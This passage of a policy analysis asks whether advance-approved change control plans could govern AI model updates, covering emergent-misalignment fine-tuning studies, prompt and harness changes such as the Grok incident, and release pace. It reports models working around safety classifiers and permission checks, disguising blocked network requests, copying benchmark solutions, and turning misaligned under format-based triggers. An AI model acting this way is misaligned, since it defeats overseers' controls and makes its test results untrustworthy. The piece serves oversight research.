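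OpenAI had set out to change the model's personality, but fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on a wide range of unrelated subjects. In research published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked it about subjects unrelated to coding, it sometimes advocated wiping out humanity or gave dangerous advice. They called this "emergent misalignment". Versions trained on secure answers to the same requests did not show it.

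The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked because they gave interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen before the experiment.

Later experiments produced the same effect with other kinds of training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and also by rewarding a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, from 0% to 40.7%.

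Other models barely changed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured how far each moved from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible behaviour (1). The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. The two newest models moved least, which is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method may have been a poor fit for Qwen's unusual design.

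All these experiments used deliberately bad data, which a responsible developer would try to avoid. A more realistic worry is that a few bad examples might slip into a large and mostly sound dataset. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting models looked almost normal on the usual questions, but became misaligned much more often when a system prompt told them to put the answer in a Python string, a format resembling the code they had trained on. In another experiment, the harmful data were recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison.

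| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

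Training data with only 5% insecure code still had some effect when the prompts resembled that data. Further training on 10,000 good examples reduced the misalignment in GPT-4o but did not remove it. The model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when told to use the Python format, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless, according to earlier studies that Domingues and colleagues cite.

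A plan that tested only the skill the developer meant to change would miss all of this. A tumour detector cannot start giving dangerous financial advice after retraining, so the FDA has not had to ask device makers to test for that kind of side effect.

### A plan entry for adding languages

Suppose the developer of a general-purpose assistant wants to improve its Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. This is a fairly easy case, because the change has a clear purpose and the developer can measure whether it worked. An entry in a plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

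| Part of the entry | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| Specification | Fine-tune the latest version on up to 200,000 conversations in the three languages, with native speakers checking a random sample. Do not add tools or change the reward signals. |
| Planned benefit | On 3,000 unseen questions in each new language, accuracy must be at least 5 points higher than the original's. |
| Existing skills | In each of 20 categories, such as medicine, coding and French, the lower bound on the change must be no worse than −1 point against both the original and the latest version. |
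| Lost answers | At most 4% of the questions that the latest version got right may become wrong. |
| Refusals | In every language, the model must refuse harmful requests at a rate no more than 1 point below the original's rate in English. |
| Unplanned abilities | Scores on tests of dangerous skills, in any language, may be at most 2 points above the original's score in English. |
| Unplanned behaviour | Deception, sycophancy and similar faults may become at most 1 point more common than in the original. Encouragement of violence or self-harm must stay below 0.1%. Testers ask each question plainly and in the languages, topics and formats of the training data. |
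| Human testers | People outside the training team use the model for a week. A written concern stops the release until the developer has investigated it. |
| Withdrawal | Keep the previous version ready. Restore it within 24 hours if the model breaks one of these limits in use, and tell the regulator. |

The tests for existing skills use two baselines, as the FDA advises for devices. The limits on refusals and dangerous skills are set relative to the original model's performance in English, because it may have understood Swahili too poorly to help with a dangerous request in that language. Its low Swahili scores on dangerous skills would be an unfair baseline, since almost any improvement in the language would raise scores above them.

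The core of the entry is regression testing, a familiar method in software. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which a company keeps a fixed set of important cases and past failures and reruns it whenever the model or its prompts change. The paper recommends checking for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private information, then accepting the change or returning to the old version.

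The row on lost answers measures changes that an average hides. Suppose the latest version answers 9,000 of 10,000 medical questions correctly. The new version gets 300 of those wrong but answers 280 others correctly, so its score falls by only 0.2 points. The lower bound on the change is about −0.6 points, which is within the margin. Yet 3.3% of the answers that were correct before are now wrong, so the new version would fail under a 3% limit. The developer would also have to ask the latest version the same questions twice, since models often vary their answers and some of the 300 may have changed by chance.

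*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these lost answers "negative flips". It found no single signal that reliably predicted which answers would be lost, so the developer has to test for them directly.

### Would the entry have caught either problem?

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would not have fitted this entry, because OpenAI changed the reward signals, so it would have needed a separate one. If that entry had used the same tests, the update would probably have passed the rows on skills and refusals. It might well have failed the row on unplanned behaviour, which includes sycophancy. But sycophancy is easy to include now that the update's problems are well known. A regulator who approved a plan in early 2025 could easily have accepted a list of tests that left out sycophancy, as OpenAI did.

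The row on human testers is more useful because it does not require anyone to predict the fault. Testers who thought the model felt off could have delayed the release until OpenAI investigated why. But nobody can set a pass mark for an impression. A company under pressure might dismiss a concern after an afternoon's investigation, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the company had broken its plan.

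Emergent misalignment is a harder test. Suppose a contractor supplies the Swahili conversations, and 5% of those about health contain dangerous advice that the native speakers miss in their sample check. The developer's English questions might not reveal the problem, even if people who asked about their health in Swahili received harmful answers. Under the entry, testers use the languages, topics and formats of the training data, so they would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

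Testers would have to guess which features matter, though. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a formatting instruction was enough to trigger the fault. Three languages, ten topics and five formats make 150 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 answers, testers need about 3,000 fault-free answers to different questions. Testing every combination to that standard would take about 450,000 answers.

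People cannot read that many answers, so another model would have to judge most of them. AI judges need checking too. Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI models score the same 100 answers and found only moderate agreement. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on device plans sets no standard for validating AI judges, and proposes that makers also document an independent clinical evaluation when a judge has selected an update. A general-purpose assistant has no clinical outcome to measure, but a developer could have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions.

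### Is broad testing enough?

There is a good case that a plan approved in advance could cover fine-tuning, because emergent misalignment is often easy to see if someone looks for it. Domingues and colleagues found that even scores on the original eight questions put fine-tuned models in roughly the same order as scores on their own 3,202 test items, with a correlation of 0.84. A developer that ran a broad set of tests would therefore usually notice a badly affected model.

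Broad tests also find problems that a single score hides, as two small studies illustrate. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that compared successive versions of text-classification software. Across three updates, it flagged 16 cases where behaviour had become worse, 11 of them serious enough to block a release, even though a new version could do better overall. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models by type of task and found that some newer ones failed at structured data tasks while the database code they wrote stayed stable.

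Adjusting the training can reduce the risk of misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o to almost normal with only 120 examples of secure code. In their experiments, ordinary tests showed a problem only when at least 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

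However, a zero on an ordinary test does not prove that nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o associated with toxic characters. The pattern grew stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the test for misaligned answers. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions but had become noticeably more discriminatory. Models with identical scores often differed a lot in their faults, especially in how often they deceived users.

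Based on these results, a plan could require checks beyond the usual tests. The developer could monitor the internal pattern that Wang and colleagues found, although this might not reveal other kinds of faults. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its later scores on particular questions. If that holds for larger models, a developer could use it to choose which questions to test most heavily.

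Broad regression testing seems enough to show that a retrained model has kept its known skills and does not have common faults, but no method tried so far can show that it has no new faults. A regulator could still reasonably approve the languages entry in advance, because the data are limited in purpose, native speakers check them and the developer can restore the old version within about a day. An entry that let the developer change its reward signals would be much harder to justify. The regulator should also receive the test results each time the model is retrained, as the FDA does under a comparability protocol for a drug, because the tests are weaker than those it relies on for a device.

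### When a customer fine-tunes the model

Dubiński and colleagues, who were outside customers, used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data that included insecure code and poisonous recipes. A plan for this kind of fine-tuning would have to cover changes that the developer does not choose.

The customer is a poor candidate to hold the plan. A law firm that trains a model on its contracts can judge whether the model drafts better contracts, but probably can't test whether it has become more deceptive or better at helping hackers. The developer controls the weights, so it can run the same safety tests on every customer's model before the customer can use it. It can also switch off a model that causes harm, although that would break any product the customer had built on it.

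The FDA has been considering a similar division of work for medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI. The discussion paper asks 26 questions and is not guidance, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One idea is that the owner of a foundation model could send the FDA a file about it, and device makers could then draw on that file in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorize the model for any device use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

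For a frontier model, the developer would have to take on more of the responsibility, because the dangers a regulator cares most about come from the general model and not from the customer's product. The developer's plan could set limits that apply to every customer, such as the amount of data and the strength of training. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, to 3% of its usual value, they removed about three-quarters of GPT-4o's misalignment after training on insecure code, and the model kept almost all of its performance on the task. The customer would still be responsible for testing whether the model did its job. Under the EU's indicative one-third test, by contrast, few customers would count as the provider of a modified model.

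Scale is the main difficulty. Suppose 10,000 customers fine-tune a model and 1% of the results are misaligned. If the developer's tests misclassify 5% of both aligned and misaligned models, they will pass five of the 100 misaligned models and reject 495 of the 9,900 aligned ones. Someone would have to review 590 rejected models, most of them aligned, and many customers would complain about the delay. The developer may also be unable to read the training data closely if it includes confidential records.

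A customer who fine-tunes again each month would face the same tests every time. The regulator could not look at each customer's model, so it would approve the testing system once and then check how well that system worked.

### When anyone can download the weights

A plan cannot cover what strangers do with published weights. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model has made no promise to any regulator and may be anonymous. The developer cannot test the result, since it may never learn that the new version exists.

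It also cannot reverse the release. OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on servers it controlled. Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, pointed out at the time that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back." A developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

A company that downloads a model and sells a product based on it is easier to regulate. It can be identified, it has customers, and it can withdraw its product, so it could hold its own plan. But it would have to test the whole model, because the original developer would no longer be involved, and many small companies could not afford that.

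For everyone else, the regulator can realistically act only before the developer publishes the weights. It would have to decide whether the model was acceptable in every form that people could easily give it, not only the form the developer tested. The developer could help by fine-tuning the model before release and measuring what changed. The results might differ greatly between models, as they did for Ministral and Qwen in the study by Domingues and colleagues. But those tests used 13 known datasets and one set of training settings, and people who download a model can use any data and settings.

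## Could it cover changes to prompts, tools and other scaffolding?

If a regulator approved only a model's weights, the developer could rewrite the model's instructions, connect it to new tools or give it a longer memory without seeking approval again. Some of these changes greatly affect what the system can do, and a developer can make them in an afternoon.

### Same weights, better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two kinds of scaffolding, which testers usually call harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

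The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

The two best scores are not strictly comparable because they came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra therefore did better with a good memory and no reasoning effort than with a poor memory and maximum effort.

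Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was tested in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

OpenAI had already seen the harness's effect in July. Puzzled by Sol's low scores, its staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used the better settings, so a regulator that relied on the official score would have underestimated products already on sale.

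### How much does scaffolding usually matter?

Memory helps more in puzzle games than in most work, so Astra may be an extreme case. Researchers have also tested models on software tasks, where the model has to fix or extend a real program and hidden tests check the result.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models of similar ability in three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold could not retry a failed step or check the model's work, while the fullest did both and could return to an earlier point after an error. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds that programmers already use. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested one model on biological data analysis in three scaffolds.

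| Model | Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Biological data analysis | 38.4% | 61.7% | *SpatialBench* |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 coding tasks | 52.5% | 65.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | The same 100 tasks | 55.0% | 63.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | The same 100 tasks | 52.0% | 60.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Inkling | 642 coding tasks | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
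| Kimi K3 | The same 642 tasks | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | The same 642 tasks | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. Dan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the model explained 2.7%.

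The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their simplest scaffold bare and chose models that were hard to tell apart. Two of the three models that Dan and colleagues tested solved nearly every task, so a better scaffold could add little. The weakest model, Inkling, had the results that varied most.

Stronger models may also depend less on scaffolding for familiar work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across several coding scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which it counts together, scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a much larger one on running time. But Astra was one of the strongest models available and still gained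 36 points from a better memory. So a developer can't assume that a scaffolding change is minor because the last one was.

A regulator would also get more reliable evidence by testing the whole system. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings from agent tests would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding more tasks would have raised the scores for model rankings by at most 0.10, because the tests included too few scaffolds.

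### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Scaffolding can also change how a system behaves without changing its abilities. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that ran before posts reached the chatbot. The update unexpectedly added outdated instructions to Grok's input, where they remained for 16 hours until xAI switched off Grok's replies on X.

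Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8. They experimented with removing parts of the instructions and traced the problem to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread instead of refusing.

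xAI said the cause was independent of the language model, so a regulator that had approved Grok's weights would have had no reason to look at the update. The company also said that it normally tests Grok together with its prompt and tools before releasing a change.

Its account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Either way, the company had changed the instructions without changing the weights.

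In an earlier, smaller incident in February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025).

### One model under two names

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have "identical model weights" according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organizations Anthropic has vetted get direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way in June.

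Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second AI model examines the flagged conversations, and the results from both stages determine whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked on most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

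The difference between the two products is large. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 5, another recent model, succeeded in 131. Anthropic published no cybersecurity results for Fable 5.1, because the safeguards triggered so consistently in these tests that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

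A regulator that approved the weights would therefore be approving two very different products. If Anthropic moved a customer from Fable to Mythos, or loosened the probe, the customer could do much more damage with the same weights. The regulator would have to approve each configuration, including its safeguards and who may use it.

### Eight questions for a scaffolding change

A plan that listed every future prompt and tool would be out of date within weeks. The nuclear approach suits scaffolding better, because the developer would judge each change against an agreed safety analysis when the change came up. For an AI assistant, that analysis would describe the harms the developer had considered, the accounts and websites the assistant could reach, the safeguards limiting it, and its scores on tests of dangerous skills.

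The developer could then ask whether a change would:

1. let the assistant act on live systems, such as email or payments, that the analysis does not list
2. remove or weaken a safeguard that the analysis relies on, such as a filter, a line in the prompt or a person's approval
3. let the assistant work for longer without a person checking than the analysis assumes
4. raise its score on a test of dangerous skills by more than the analysis allows
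5. make it available to people who, according to the analysis, would not have it
6. expose it to text from strangers, such as web pages or social media posts, that the analysis did not consider
7. create a kind of harm that the analysis does not cover
8. alter the tests or the monitoring so that the developer could no longer compare results or notice harm.

Questions 4, 7 and 8 adapt the NRC's criteria on radiation doses, new types of accident and methods of calculation. If every answer is no, the developer can release the change and keep a record of its reasons. Otherwise, the change needs approval unless the regulator has already authorized that kind of change in a plan and the new version passes the agreed tests.

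Question 4 needs a number. Suppose the analysis sets a ceiling of 50% on a hacking test, and the original assistant scores 30%. Under a rule like the NRC's for radiation doses, the score could rise by a tenth of the gap between the score and the ceiling, or 2 percentage points, without approval. As with device updates, the developer should compare every change with the original assistant's 30% score.

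The table applies the questions to three changes: a prompt reworded to make the assistant match the user's tone, a longer memory like the one that helped Astra, and unsupervised internet access.

| Question | Reworded prompt | Longer memory | Unsupervised internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New live systems? | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Weaker safeguard? | Only tests can tell | Probably not | Yes, if a person used to approve each action |
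| 3. Longer without a check? | No | Probably | Yes |
| 4. More dangerous skill? | Unlikely | Probably, unless the original tests used the same memory | Probably |
| 5. New users? | No | No | No |
| 6. Text from strangers? | No | No | Yes |
| 7. New kind of harm? | Only tests can tell | Possibly | Yes |
| 8. Weaker tests or monitoring? | No | Possibly | Possibly |

### The reworded prompt

The developer has to answer questions 2 and 7 by testing. An engineer who only read the new line would probably answer no to all eight questions, but one of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's replies also told it to reflect the tone of a post. The developer could run the same few thousand conversations, many of them hostile, with the old and new prompts and compare how often each produces a harmful answer.

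A plan approved in advance could cover most rewording on those terms and name the lines that the developer may not remove. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat product, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. If a safety analysis relied on such instructions, deleting one would mean answering yes to question 2, however small the edit.

Screening would not have stopped the July update to Grok if, as xAI said, the instructions were added by accident, because nobody would have known there was a change to screen. The plan would also need an automatic check that compares the full instructions the model receives with the last version the developer approved. If they differ, the check would block the update. Requiring a second person to approve every change would deal with the February incident.

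Developers also use prompts to fix problems quickly. About a week after the MechaHitler posts, xAI found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and changed the prompts to stop this (Willison, 2025). A regulator should not delay such fixes. Drug companies can strengthen a warning as soon as they notify the FDA, and a regulator could similarly let AI developers tighten their instructions immediately and send the test results afterwards.

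### The longer memory

A longer memory lets an assistant keep working on a long task without losing track, even if it has the same filters and can reach only the same accounts. Many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, are long, so the developer would have to repeat its tests of dangerous skills. If the hacking score in the earlier example rose from 30% to 37%, the change would need approval even though 37% is well below the ceiling.

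The developer could avoid this by using the longer memory in its original tests. The approved score would then already reflect it, and the developer could switch it on later without a new application, provided the answers to the other questions were no.

Question 8 is easy to overlook here. ARC Prize notes that it cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra. Outside evaluators who judge a system partly by reading its notes are less able to notice a problem if the developer moves those notes into a form they cannot read. A plan could allow the change if the developer gave the evaluators access to the stored reasoning.

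### Internet access without supervision

Giving an assistant unsupervised internet access would mean answering yes to at least four questions, because the assistant could send messages, fill in forms, download programs and come across web pages that strangers had written to mislead it.

Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, given an open internet connection, contacted code-hosting websites in 32 of 642 runs and, in 25 of those, downloaded the project it was supposed to be fixing. In an earlier round, another leading model copied published solutions word for word in 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of its solutions held up once the testers blocked GitHub, the site they came from. When the testers closed the connection, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised one outside request as permitted traffic, but the system refused it.

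A plan could still cover a narrow kind of access. In the FDA's invented example, the maker of the skin lesion software could add any phone camera that met fixed specifications. A regulator could let a developer add websites that the assistant may read but not write to, if the developer checked each one and logged every visit. The software should block all other sites. A list of forbidden sites would be weaker, because the developer would have to think of every dangerous site in advance.

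The developer should have to apply for full access, and to show how it would stop the assistant in the middle of a task and what it would do about messages the assistant had already sent.

### What if customers build the scaffolding?

One objection is that these questions apply only to the developer's own products, while customers build most scaffolding themselves. Some of it works better than the developer's. In *SpatialBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.7% in a harness from an outside company, Latch, and 48.1% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has a self-reported score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The two scores may not come from the same games, but no approval of Anthropic's own products would have covered the Strands scaffolding.

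A developer can deal with some of this through its conditions of use. It could require customers to have a person approve payments, or to ask permission before connecting the model to industrial equipment, and cut off anyone who refused. But the developer sees only the requests that reach its model, so it may not know that a customer has removed the approval step. Criminals will also ignore the conditions.

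It would be more useful to test the model in strong scaffolds before release and base the approval on the highest score. Anthropic tested the cyber skills of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, which is a good start. But for ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in building an attack on the browser engine in Google Chrome, it used the plain harness that the test's creators supply. Even a very small change to that harness, telling the model to keep trying each time it stopped early, raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 steps out of 16. A determined customer would probably change the scaffold more than that.

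Each of ARC Prize's runs of Astra covered a single test and cost about $17,000 to $50,000. A frontier developer can afford to repeat such tests in several scaffolds, but it cannot test scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. The regulator could ask it to repeat the tests every six months with the best scaffolds then available. If a score exceeded the limit in question 4, the developer would have to apply for approval or strengthen its safeguards, as if it had made the change itself.

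Monitoring covers some of the remaining gap, because requests from every customer's scaffold pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic's probe screens all of Fable's traffic. The safeguards also block some harmless work, which Anthropic accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin. They could still miss a harmful task that a customer splits into harmless-looking pieces.

The model may also get around controls. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but at that rate a service handling ten million responses a day could have up to 1,000 cases daily.

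For a model with published weights, only the tests before release would help, so the regulator should leave a wider margin in them for scaffolds that do not exist yet.

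## Could a regulator authorize a series of new model versions in advance?

Fine-tuning and new scaffolding alter a model that reviewers have already examined, but a new version may be a different model that the developer has trained from scratch and released under the same name with a higher number. If a regulator reviewed every version from the beginning, the length of its reviews would limit how often developers could release new versions. Authorizing a series in advance would mean accepting models that nobody had built yet.

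### How fast new versions arrive

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into one index of model capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

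OpenAI has released versions at a similar pace. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI's table of models dates GPT-5.2 to December 11. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on February 5, 2026, then GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. That is at least five new versions in the 266 days after GPT-5.2, or about one every 53 days.

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index | About 49 days |
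| Average gap between OpenAI versions, December 2025 to September 2026 | About 53 days |
| FDA's goal for a 510(k) decision | 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company |
| FDA's goal for a PMA decision without an outside panel | 180 days, with the same exclusion |
| Actual median for AI devices cleared by 510(k) in 2024 | 151 days |

If GPT-5.2 had been a device and OpenAI had applied on its release date, a review of median length would have ended on May 11, 2026, three months after GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

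Reviewers could work faster on a frontier model, since they would not have to wait for a clinical trial. The voluntary US scheme gives the government up to 30 days, but that is more than half the usual gap between OpenAI's versions, and informal reviews can take longer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks in 2026 because of safety concerns, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. It complains that nobody knows why the models were too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A plan agreed in advance would at least put the criteria in writing.

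The newsletter article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that society could lose more from delaying a frontier model than from delaying a medicine, because the model could be useful across the whole economy. It also says that large companies can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups and universities cannot. Society loses the most from waiting when a new version brings large gains, but those versions are also the most likely to bring new dangers. The case for a change control plan therefore rests mostly on smaller updates.

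A plan would have to set its limits by test results rather than model names, because a developer can call any model a minor update. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 have similar names, but Epoch AI puts the difference between them at about 8 points on its index. That is also the average gap in 2026 between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which are about four months behind.

### What the case for a plan assumes

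No published proposal appears to apply PCCPs to frontier models by name, though some publications come close. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls the PCCP the "regulatory hinge" for medical agents that keep learning after release, but it is about medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, recommends that developers of general-purpose models document and share "planned and foreseeable modifications", but does not propose that a regulator authorize them in advance. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) cites the FDA's plans and tests whether updates to language models stay within a scope that the developer declared beforehand, but the models it tests are much smaller than frontier models.

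A supporter of advance authorization would need to assume that:

1. the version now on sale is safe enough to serve as a baseline
2. the developer can specify what later versions will do better
3. the agreed tests would reveal a dangerous version
4. the developer will run the tests honestly and hold back any version that fails
5. the main danger begins at release, so a check just before release comes in time.

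For the bedside monitor in the FDA's example, all five are reasonable. For frontier models, each is doubtful to some degree.

### Is the version now on sale a safe baseline?

Congress lets the FDA authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that drug reviewers can make that kind of finding because reviewers know most of the ways a drug can cause harm. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and reviewers can use a long record of past cases to estimate how likely and how severe it will be.

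Reviewers of AI models have no comparable list, and for many harms nobody can assign a probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model with the financial regulators who ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices. The AI Now Institute (2024) similarly concluded that FDA-style approval works best for a particular application and that identifying every possible harm from a base model may be intractable.

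A regulator could instead make a narrower finding that the current version, with its safeguards in place, stays below certain capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such policies. METR notes that the policies it studied set thresholds for capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. A finding based on these thresholds would be much weaker than "safe and effective", and it would not cover sycophancy or bad medical advice, which would need limits of their own.

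The finding would also go out of date as customers built better scaffolding around the same model. A plan for frontier models should therefore expire, perhaps after a year.

### Can the developer specify the gains?

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in stages, would have developers use scaling laws to predict a model's abilities before training it. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's accuracy on its training task to the amount of computation and data. Developers would give a range for each prediction, wider for an unusual model, and prepare safeguards that could handle abilities somewhat beyond that range.

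Scaling laws are less useful when a company finds a new way to improve a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 and trained to reason before answering. It did much better at mathematics and coding than other frontier models, without the huge increase in training computation that many had expected. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects. A forecast based on size would have missed both gains.

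Usama and Qadir tried to measure how well updates keep to their declared purpose. In their method, the developer defines a region of inputs, such as medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the definition before training, so that it cannot redraw the region later. It then runs the old and new models on the same traffic and counts the changed decisions outside the region:

leakage = changed decisions outside the region ÷ all decisions outside the region

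The test needs no answer key because it compares the models only with each other. Usama and Qadir ran it on models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by narrow updates fell inside the declared region. Although one medical update to a Qwen model raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, it changed 9.9% of the decisions there, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong.

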